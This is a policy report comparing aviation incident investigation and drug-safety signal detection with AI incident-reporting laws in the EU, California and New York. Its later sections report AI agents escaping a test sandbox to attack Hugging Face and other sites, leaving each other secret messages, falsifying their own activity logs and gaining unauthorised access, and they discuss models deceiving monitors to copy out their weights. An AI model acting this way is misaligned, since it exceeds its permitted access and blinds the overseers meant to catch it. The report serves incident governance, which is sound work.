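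ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, and AIN (2025) put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. NASA counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts since 1976, or about one alert for every 280 reports. By comparison, Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted an average of 110 airliner accidents a year worldwide from 2020 to 2024, about 12 of them fatal. Investigators who waited for accidents would have far fewer cases to learn from, although the two counts are not directly comparable because ASRS covers one country and includes private flying.

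Voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report. If reports of a problem rise from 100 to 200, the events may have doubled, or pilots may have started reporting one in five instead of one in ten. When reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's scheme fell in 2025, the foundation could not tell whether flying had become safer or staff had stopped taking part.

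The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data for trends, and adds that nobody investigates most of the reports. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. A similar system for AI could reveal a new kind of failure, but it could not show which developer's models fail most often, because the developer that reported most candidly would look the worst.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

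On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS had acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

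The Lion Air crash also followed a near miss. The day before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. Their maintenance entry omitted some of the most important symptoms, and the aircraft went back into service.

The authorities had 132 days between the crashes. Indonesia published a preliminary report within a month of the first. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and Boeing began to revise the software. The FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet no major regulator grounded it before the second crash. Notification and investigation had largely worked, but the FAA, which had the most information, judged that a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing prepared the fix, and the other regulators deferred to it.

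After the second crash, they stopped deferring:

| Date in March 2019 | Regulators that grounded or barred the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, among others |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 11 March, the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. It changed its position two days later, when satellite data and evidence from the crash site suggested that the two flights had behaved alike.

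Each regulator could ground the aircraft without anyone's consent, because the Chicago Convention recognises each state's sovereignty over its own airspace. Nobody convened a meeting, and ICAO took no part in the decision. China acted first, knowing only that two new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar circumstances. Each further grounding probably made the next one easier, since a regulator that let the aircraft fly had to explain why it disagreed with the others. The groundings could also be reversed if the crashes turned out to be unrelated, although airlines would have lost money.

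The aircraft's return was much less coordinated. The United States cleared it in November 2020, and Canada and the EU followed in January 2021. China approved it in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. The European regulator reviewed the design itself before accepting American approval.

The Ethiopian investigation shows how Annex 13 works in a difficult case. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France to be read, as the annex recommends for states without the equipment, and published a preliminary report in less than a month. The final report came out in December 2022, nearly three years after the twelve-month target. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, then published comments objecting that the report did not adequately address the crew's performance.

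### Audits and access to routes

ICAO has audited its members' safety oversight since 1999. Its auditors check a country's laws, staffing, inspections and accident investigations, and ICAO publishes the results. The auditors found that many states lacked written procedures for investigations, and those states tended to have more failings. ICAO can publicise a failing, but effective penalties come from states that control access to valuable routes.

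The FAA has rated foreign regulators against ICAO's standards since 1992. If a country fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones, and US airlines may not use their own flight numbers to sell seats on its airlines' flights. Mexico failed in 2021 and regained its rating in 2023. The EU has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban every airline a national regulator oversees, as it did with Indonesia in 2007. The last Indonesian airlines came off the list in 2018.

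These measures can reinforce one another. In 2015, ICAO's auditors found a significant safety concern in Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's rating later that year. Thailand rebuilt its aviation authority. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

Restricting access works best against countries whose airlines need to fly to richer markets. It puts much less pressure on a country with a huge domestic market. Access restrictions also did nothing to prevent the MAX crashes. The EU had taken Lion Air off its list of banned airlines in 2016, and the design fault came from the United States, whose regulator was assessing other countries' regulators.

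### What carries over to AI

Frontier developers, like aircraft manufacturers, are few, and a disaster at one would damage public trust in the others. The roles in Annex 13 also fit AI fairly well. In the shipping example, the port's country would be the state of occurrence, the shipping company's country the state of the operator, and the developer's country the state of design. Under rules like Annex 13, the port's country would have to notify the other two immediately, and they would have to share what they knew.

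But the port's country would not know whom to notify, because a flood of requests to the port's computers does not identify the model behind it the way registration marks identify an aircraft. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, therefore recommends more reliable ways of tracing agents.

Aircraft are also more uniform than AI systems. Regulators approve a design, and many nearly identical copies fly for decades, so if one has a defect, the others may have it too. Developers can change a hosted AI model at any time, and each customer adds different tools and instructions, so the system that failed may no longer exist when investigators arrive. But repairs are also faster, because a developer can correct a hosted model for every customer at once, whereas the United States grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

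A crashed airliner is hard to hide, but an AI incident may be visible only to the developer. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how Anthropic itself disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live US government website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. Officials processed none of the applications, and an outsider would have had little chance of discovering that a model had submitted them. AI regulators therefore depend on developers to report even serious incidents candidly.

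They also lack an equivalent of the flight recorder. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators would need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Developers can record most of this for the models they host, so the main obstacle is getting access to it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, US congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs. His office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released them. Under Annex 13, the lead investigator is entitled to "unhampered access" to flight recorders and all other relevant material.

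### Proposals for an AI investigation board

The Hugging Face attack led to several American proposals for independent investigations. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). In September, experts called for a new federal investigative agency (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal for such a board from members of both parties in Congress.

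GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements that would encourage early, candid reports. The EU leaves the investigation to the provider. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that providers of AI systems do not have to report the result, although the EU's Code of Practice sets higher expectations for developers of the most capable models.

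A competent investigator could establish many of the causes of an AI incident without understanding the model's reasoning, because many are ordinary engineering failures. Casar's letter, for example, says OpenAI's own response revealed improper sandboxing (isolation of the test environment) and poor security practices. Other developers could check for such failures straight away. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent", and a model's reasons remain hard to trace, which seriously limits what a board could conclude about the model itself.

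Confidential reporting is harder to transfer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reports. But a pilot who reports to ASRS is one among many thousands, whereas there are so few frontier developers that a useful description of an incident could easily identify the company and perhaps the team. ASRS also spares individuals from penalties for honest mistakes, while a broad safe harbour could spare a developer that had saved money on security. The FAA's conditions would be a sensible starting point, especially the exclusion of accidents and deliberate violations.

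A board also needs protection from the government that creates it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board began examining major cyberattacks in 2022. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. According to Hoefer, the White House has now asked Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how AI developers should report incidents. His department buys and uses AI, so developers may have the same misgivings about reporting to it that pilots had about the FAA.

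All these bodies would be national, but so are aviation's investigators, so that alone is no obstacle. However, AI has no equivalent of aviation's duty to let foreign investigators in. If an American model disabled a hospital in France, rules like Annex 13 would put French officials in charge of the investigation and entitle them to evidence held on servers in the United States. The US government accepts this for Boeing, whose aircraft could not fly abroad without other countries' permission. It would find this much harder to accept for a frontier model's logs, which could reveal trade secrets and methods of attack, especially if the investigators were Chinese.

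## Drug safety: finding harms in many separate reports

A doctor whose patient has a heart attack while taking a new painkiller often can't tell whether the drug was responsible, because people who don't take it have heart attacks too. Drug regulators therefore compare large numbers of reports to look for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible new harm and need investigation. Some AI harms are also hard to identify from a single case. If a chatbot worsens the delusions of one user in 50,000, each family may blame the illness, and only someone who compares their accounts would suspect the chatbot.

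### Why trials miss harms

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, explains in *Regulation and Prequalification* that trials test a drug on relatively few selected people for a short time. A rare harm may therefore not occur in a trial at all. If a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26 percent chance of producing a case. A delayed harm may appear after the trial has ended, and a harm that affects only pregnant women will not appear if the trial excluded them.

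Thalidomide caused both a delayed harm and one that affected a particular group. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that the drug reached 46 countries under various brand names and was advertised as completely safe. Some patients who took it for eight months or longer developed tingling and cramps. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that these cases led the doctor Leslie Florence to warn in the *British Medical Journal* that the drug might be toxic.

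Thalidomide did far worse damage to unborn children. Over 10,000 were born with severe malformations, most often of the limbs. The drug harmed an embryo only if the mother took it between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. Mice, the traditional laboratory test animals, are less sensitive to it than rabbits or primates. In 1961 two doctors, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, independently identified thalidomide as the cause of the malformations.

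No international system was collecting such cases, so the discovery depended on alert doctors writing to medical journals. In 1968, ten countries that already had national reporting systems founded the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring, according to *WHODrug*, a history of the programme's drug dictionary.

### From a doctor's report to VigiBase

Suppose a patient in Belize starts taking a new antibiotic and has liver failure three weeks later. The patient, their doctor or the manufacturer can report the case to the national centre for drug safety. The report gives the patient's age and sex, the reaction, its dates and outcome, the suspected drug and any other drugs the patient was taking. It does not have to show that the antibiotic caused the liver failure.

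The centre reviews the report and translates it into two standard vocabularies. WHODrug links brand names to ingredients, so analysts can count Distaval and Contergan, the British and German brands of thalidomide, as one drug. MedDRA, the vocabulary for medical events, has five levels, from specific terms up to whole organ systems. This lets analysts count cases of liver failure alone or all liver disorders together.

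The centre then sends the report, without the patient's name, to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. This non-profit foundation has about 200 staff and runs the programme under an agreement between WHO and the Swedish government. It stores the reports in a shared database, VigiBase. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* asks countries to send reports at least quarterly, preferably more often.

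By late 2024 the programme had 170 full members and 22 associates. Belize became a full member in June 2026, six years after it joined as an associate. During those six years it trained health workers and connected its reporting system to VigiBase, according to the Pan American Health Organization's announcement, *Belize Achieves Full Membership in the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* (2026).

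VigiBase held 42.4 million reports at the end of 2025. Some were apparent duplicates, which can arise when a doctor and a manufacturer both report the same patient. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026) removed these in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* and had 39.5 million reports left. They found that consumers had filed 41 percent of the reports that were not about COVID-19 vaccines, and physicians 40 percent. The Americas supplied 44 percent of the reports and Africa 1.6 percent, so a harm that occurs mainly in African patients could easily go unnoticed.

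### Finding a signal in the counts

To find a signal, analysts ask whether an event makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Take a drug with 1,000 reports in the database, 20 of which mention liver failure:

| | Reports of liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 1,000 | 2 percent |
| All other drugs | 200 | 100,000 | 0.2 percent |

The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second, or 0.02 / 0.002 = 10. Liver failure is ten times as common among reports on this drug as among reports on other drugs.

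A high ratio based on only a few reports can be due to chance, so analysts also calculate a confidence interval. Here the 95 percent interval runs from about 6.3 to 15.8. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a drug-event combination as a statistical signal if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports, and this example easily meets both conditions.

The Uppsala centre uses a related measure, the information component, which compares the number of reports with the number to expect if the drug and the event were unrelated. Liver failure appears in 220 of all 101,000 reports, so a drug with 1,000 reports should have 1,000 × 220/101,000 = 2.18 of them. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count over the expected count, after adding a half to each:

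log₂((20 + 0.5) / (2.18 + 0.5)) ≈ 2.9

Zero would mean that the drug had as many reports of liver failure as expected, and each further point means a doubling.

Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts matters most when the counts are tiny. If a rarely used drug has one report of an event and the expected count is 0.02, the ratio of observed to expected is 50. With the halves added, it falls to 1.5/0.52, or about 2.9. Without this correction, analysts would spend much of their time on single reports about rarely used drugs.

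### What the counts do not prove

The ratio compares two shares of reports, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. The database does not show how many people took the drug. Twenty cases would be alarming if 2,000 patients had taken it, but might be fewer than expected by chance if 20 million had.

The ratio can also change while the danger stays the same. If 9,000 more people report that the drug gave them nausea, liver failure's share of the drug's reports falls from 20 in 1,000 to 20 in 10,000, and the ratio drops from 10 to 1. Publicity can raise the ratio by prompting doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored. If doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people whose livers are already failing, the ratio will be high even if the drug is harmless.

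A signal is a reason to investigate. The Saudi Food and Drug Authority's *Safety Signals Identified by the SFDA (April–June) 2026* (2026) defines it as information on a "possible causal relationship" that was previously unknown or incompletely documented. Specialists then read the individual reports to check whether the reaction began after the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether something else could explain it. They may also compare the health records of people who did and did not take the drug, which show how many people took it, a number the reports lack. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, warns in its *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Statistics* that readers cannot assess a medicine's safety from the reports alone.

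### Most reactions go unreported

In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies that compared reports with the reactions researchers found by monitoring patients directly. In the median study, 94 percent of reactions had gone unreported. Severe reactions often go unreported as well. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Hospitals recorded 674 episodes over six years, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4 percent. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 72 percent of severe skin reactions to drugs.

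Uniform under-reporting has little effect on the statistics. If people report 6 percent of every kind of reaction to every drug, all four counts in the table shrink in proportion and the ratio stays at 10, though a rare event may take longer to reach five reports. Uneven reporting, however, can distort the ratio. If doctors start to report liver failure twice as often for one drug after a newspaper story about it, the drug's ratio for liver failure will roughly double.

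The system can therefore find new harms even if it misses most individual cases, as long as somebody combines the reports it receives. As in aviation, the reports cannot show how common a harm is, and a lack of complaints does not prove that a drug is safe.

### Shared evidence and national decisions

Members receive early information about possible harms and may share their own findings and decisions. A WHO newsletter reports what regulators have done. Each regulator then decides what to do in its own country, and neither WHO nor the Uppsala centre can withdraw a drug.

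Before the programme existed, countries also made separate decisions about thalidomide. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withheld approval because of the reports of nerve damage and concern about its effects in pregnancy, so the drug never went on general sale there. Companies withdrew it in Britain in November 1961, but it stayed on the Canadian market until March 1962. Doctors later found that thalidomide treats complications of leprosy, and Brazil still uses it for this. Vargesson reports that some Brazilian patients have shared their pills with people who did not know the danger, and that more children have been born with malformations.

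Decades of shared reporting have not made countries act alike. In 2021, regulators learned that the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in a small number of people, mostly young men. That October, Sweden paused Moderna's vaccine for everyone born in 1991 or later. Finland paused it only for men and boys of that age, and the United States kept offering it to all adults. Such differences can be reasonable, because countries differ in how common COVID-19 is and what other vaccines they have.

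An AI protocol could copy this division of labour. Governments would pool reports of harm, and each country would decide whether to restrict a model, for example by barring it from serving children. Even governments that reject global governance of AI would find this much easier to accept than a central authority, because they would give up no decisions. It would also be cheap, judging by the Uppsala centre's small staff.

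Sharing evidence would work best for harms that fall on a model's own users. When Finland stops giving a vaccine to young men, they are protected from its side effects whatever other countries do. But a country that bans an AI agent can still be attacked by copies running abroad, so shared evidence is not enough when the harm crosses borders.

Voluntary sharing is also fragile. In January 2026 the US government announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO, as KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) records. More than a quarter of the reports in VigiBase also appear in the FDA's database, so the system would lose a lot of evidence if American reports stopped. A country that receives a warning also needs a regulator able to act on it. WHO's *The global smart pharmacovigilance strategy* describes drug-safety systems as too often fragmented and underfunded,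 especially in poorer countries.

### Testing whether AI harms fall on particular groups

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports about AI also need to be combined to find patterns. It notes that many reporting systems never deliberately do this, and that these systems appear to have had little influence beyond individual cases. Most existing AI incident databases are also poorly suited to finding such patterns because they catalogue conspicuous one-off events, whereas VigiBase collects ordinary people's experiences of particular products.

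*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test for databases of individual experiences. The test checks whether any group makes up a larger share of the people who report harm than of the people who use the system. For example, if women are 40 percent of a chatbot's users but 70 percent of those who report that it gave them dangerous medical advice, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

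Women might be more likely to report harm, so the test needs an assumption about how much reporting varies. If women file at most 25 percent more reports per harmful event than users in general, their true risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. An analyst can update the test with each new report and stop when the evidence is strong enough. The method limits the overall chance of a false alarm, even though the analyst checks repeatedly and tests many groups at once.

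The team tried the test on American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. One version looked for groups over-represented by a factor of more than two. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been on 23 March 2021. However, the researchers knew in advance to look for myocarditis, and they had government data on who had been vaccinated.

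They also simulated complaints from people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. The same version needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average, depending on which applicants complained, to detect a group over-represented by a factor of more than 1.2. With the threshold set at 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400. Someone running such a database could therefore wait a long time for an alarm if the threshold is too high, and Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low one.

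Neither experiment used reports about chatbots. If a chatbot harmed all its users equally, the test would flag no group, because each would appear among the reports in its normal proportion. The proportional reporting ratio could still reveal the problem by comparing that chatbot with others, provided the others were less harmful.

### What is missing for AI

Estimating how often a medicine causes harm requires a denominator, the number of people who took it. Drug regulators can often estimate this from sales, prescriptions or vaccination records. The developer of a hosted model knows how many people use it, but outsiders rarely know how many are teenagers or how many use it for medical advice. Dai and colleagues' test needs this breakdown. Regulators could require developers to supply it in confidence, which would be one of the cheapest improvements available.

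**A stable product.** Every thalidomide tablet contained the same active ingredient, whereas reports on a hosted AI model may concern many versions of it. If the 20 reports of liver failure had been spread evenly over five versions of the drug, each version would have had four, one short of the minimum for a signal. Analysts could avoid this by pooling the versions, but they could then blame a current model for a fault that its developer has already corrected. Reports should therefore include the exact version number, which the software could attach automatically. Apps built on another company's model would also have to identify that model, as WHODrug identifies the active ingredient of a brand-name drug.

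**A vocabulary of harms.** The reports in VigiBase and three national databases use 24,537 different terms from MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary. AI has nothing comparable. If a companion chatbot encourages a lonely user to stop seeing friends, one person might report manipulation, another emotional dependence and a third bad advice, and a computer would count three different events. The OECD's reporting framework offers broad categories of harm, but analysts would need much finer ones. MedDRA took years of international work, and specialists still struggle to code some diseases consistently with it. A first AI vocabulary could have perhaps a few dozen terms, covering the harms regulators most want to find.

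A doctor who reports a drug reaction has usually examined the patient. Most chatbot users have no one to assess and report harm for them, and those misled by a chatbot may not realise it. The best evidence is the record of the conversation, which may contain a user's medical history, confessions or details of their sex life. Users could choose to attach it to a report, but many would understandably refuse.

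Unlike drug companies, AI developers can draw a random sample of conversations and have software count the harmful ones, without waiting for complaints. This avoids under-reporting and supplies the denominator needed to calculate a rate. If 50 of 100,000 sampled conversations encourage self-harm, the rate is 0.05 percent, and a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would have about 5,000 such cases daily. Sampling would be particularly useful for detecting a standing condition, which is a continuing harm spread over many people with no single event that begins it.

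The software would have to be very accurate, though. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless conversations, it would produce about 100 false alarms, twice the number of real cases. People would then have to read the flagged conversations, which would intrude on privacy in the same way. Regulators would also need a way to check the developer's count, perhaps by having an auditor examine part of the sample under strict confidentiality.

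Sampling would not replace reports from users either. A conversation does not show whether somebody followed bad medical advice and ended up in hospital. When people run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer has no conversations to sample, so a report from the user, a relative or a doctor may be the only evidence anyone receives.

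## What AI developers must report today

The European Union and California require developers of the most capable models to report some failures to government, and New York will add a similar duty on 1 January 2027. Nearly all of these rules apply only after someone has suffered harm. A developer can therefore lose control of a model, or have it stolen, without having to tell any government.

### The rules compared

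The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They report to national authorities, as A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Both duties depend on the Act's definition of a "serious incident", an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these results:

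- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. The Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, and give users a way to report them. After the initial report, they must send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

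California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody accesses, modifies or removes a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
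4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

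The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't extend the deadline by delaying its own conclusion.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
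|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | As in California |
| **What counts** | "Serious incident", Article 3(49) | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | "Critical safety incident", section 22757.11(d) | Same definition, section 1420(4) |
| **Must harm have occurred?** | Yes, though infringing fundamental-rights law is enough | Usually, but the theft of weights counts as a breach | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | As in California |
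| **Deadline** | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | As Article 73, plus 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Who receives it** | National authority | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, police or another suitable authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in imminent danger, as in California |
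| **Sharing abroad** | Allowed under confidentiality arrangements, not required | As Article 73 | Not required; the law lists only US recipients | Not required; the office may inform "other governmental entities" |
| **Application** | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Article 55 has applied since August 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Other governments have taken similar steps. According to Dunne (2026), Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that has the same scope and definitions as California's and New York's but adds independent audits. Zhang and colleagues describe China's official guidance on generative AI emergencies, which sorts incidents, including model tampering, into ten categories and four levels of severity. A Chinese company and an American one could therefore file the same event under different headings.

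### A theft with no known victim

Suppose a developer discovers that somebody has copied the weights of its newest model to an unknown server. As far as it knows, nobody has been hurt. The developer can't switch off the stolen copy, and whoever holds it can remove its safeguards, so other governments would presumably want to know at once.

Article 73 doesn't require a report. The model is not in itself a high-risk system, and the theft has caused none of the listed harms.

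A developer that signed the EU's Code has five days to report the exfiltration of model weights, because the Code counts it as a serious cybersecurity breach. A developer that didn't sign could argue that it doesn't have to report yet, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident requires a harmful result. The duty is also uncertain if the model is unreleased. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Code's duties as covering a model's whole life cycle, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Article 55 duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market.

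In California the theft of the weights is not reportable, because nobody has died or been injured. Their value doesn't matter, because SB 53 counts damage to intangible property only when it arises from something the model does, and here a person stole them. Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, so the developer could know that the thieves were planning an attack and still have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone. New York's shorter deadline makes no difference, because nothing in this case triggers it.

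If the model instead deceived the developer's monitoring system to copy out its own weights, both states would require a report, provided the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Yet a copy on an unknown server may be just as dangerous if a person stole it.

If the thieves later injure somebody, the theft becomes reportable, but the developer may never learn of the injury. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of rules that require reporting only after confirmed harm. The developer sees the theft, or sees a model help with a weapon, but the harm occurs outside its systems.

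Deleting the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the first item would close the gap, but it would also require a report whenever an employee accessed the weights without authorization, even by accident. A better amendment would require a report whenever weights leave the developer's control, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### What developers reported in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the first public test of California's law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the attack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI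 was running.

The second reason is doubtful. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. They found that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. This looks much like deception that subverts monitoring. OpenAI could still have argued that this behaviour did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. That test is vague, and the developer is the first to apply it.

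Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California that month to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify* that the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage that information.

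OpenAI filed a report with the EU after its agents hijacked a German wiki, but nobody has explained which obligation it was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report another incident in May, involving the software library RubyGems. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute attributes this inconsistent reporting partly to uncertainty about what the law covers, and recommends reading the law more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily.

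The victim in the Australian case was a foreign government, but none of the rules in the table requires a developer, or the authority that receives its report, to inform the country where the harm occurred. Aviation rules require such notice to be given immediately.

### The OECD's definition and the public databases

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has the closest thing to a shared international definition of an AI incident. It defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The definition covers indirect harm but excludes merely possible harm, which the OECD calls a hazard.

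In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria. These include how autonomous the system was, whether several systems interacted, whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and who was affected. The framework is voluntary, but it could still shape mandatory reporting forms, because the European Commission (2025) wrote in its draft guidance on Article 73 of the AI Act that monitoring under the Act would align with it "wherever possible".

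Public databases collect AI incidents whether or not the law requires developers to report them. The OECD's monitor automatically gathers and classifies news stories, while the AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. Both can record only what somebody has made public. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Meta has since disclosed incidents in which its agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

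Even a heavily publicised event is hard to count. The AI Incident Database (2026) groups 12 reports on the Hugging Face attack under one incident number, while the OECD's monitor has at least two entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, describes a breach in which no customer data was stolen. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated a week later, adds four other platforms and mentions the removal of data. AI wrote both summaries. The second entry partly corrects the first, but someone counting entries would find two incidents and might not notice the correction.

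Sidhu and colleagues surveyed these laws and databases in July 2026, in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, and found three main things missing.

There is no shared definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD and the EU count only harm that has occurred. None of the laws examined defines the word "incident" on its own. Nobody has settled when an incident ends, or whether a fault that recurs in a thousand copies counts as one incident or a thousand.

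No widely used system collects reports of AI near misses. Reporting laws mostly exclude them, and journalists seldom hear about them.

**Common templates.** The European Commission's form identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version. The OECD asks more about how people were using the system. A proposal from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asks for extensive technical documents. The "end date" on the Commission's form is also ambiguous. If a hospital shuts out a rogue agent in April and the developer corrects the model in May, either month could count. Sidhu and colleagues offer their own template, but regulators would have to adopt it.

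These differences matter most when regulators want to combine reports from several countries, as drug regulators do.

### Why the developer knows first

A developer that hosts its model can read the logs, run software that flags suspicious activity, and compare incidents across all its customers. A victim usually sees only its own part of the event. The developer isn't always first to notice, since Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. But Hugging Face could tell only that some automated attacker had broken in, and OpenAI had to identify the models.

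Monitoring software also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A developer may therefore need reports from its customers before it can interpret its own logs.

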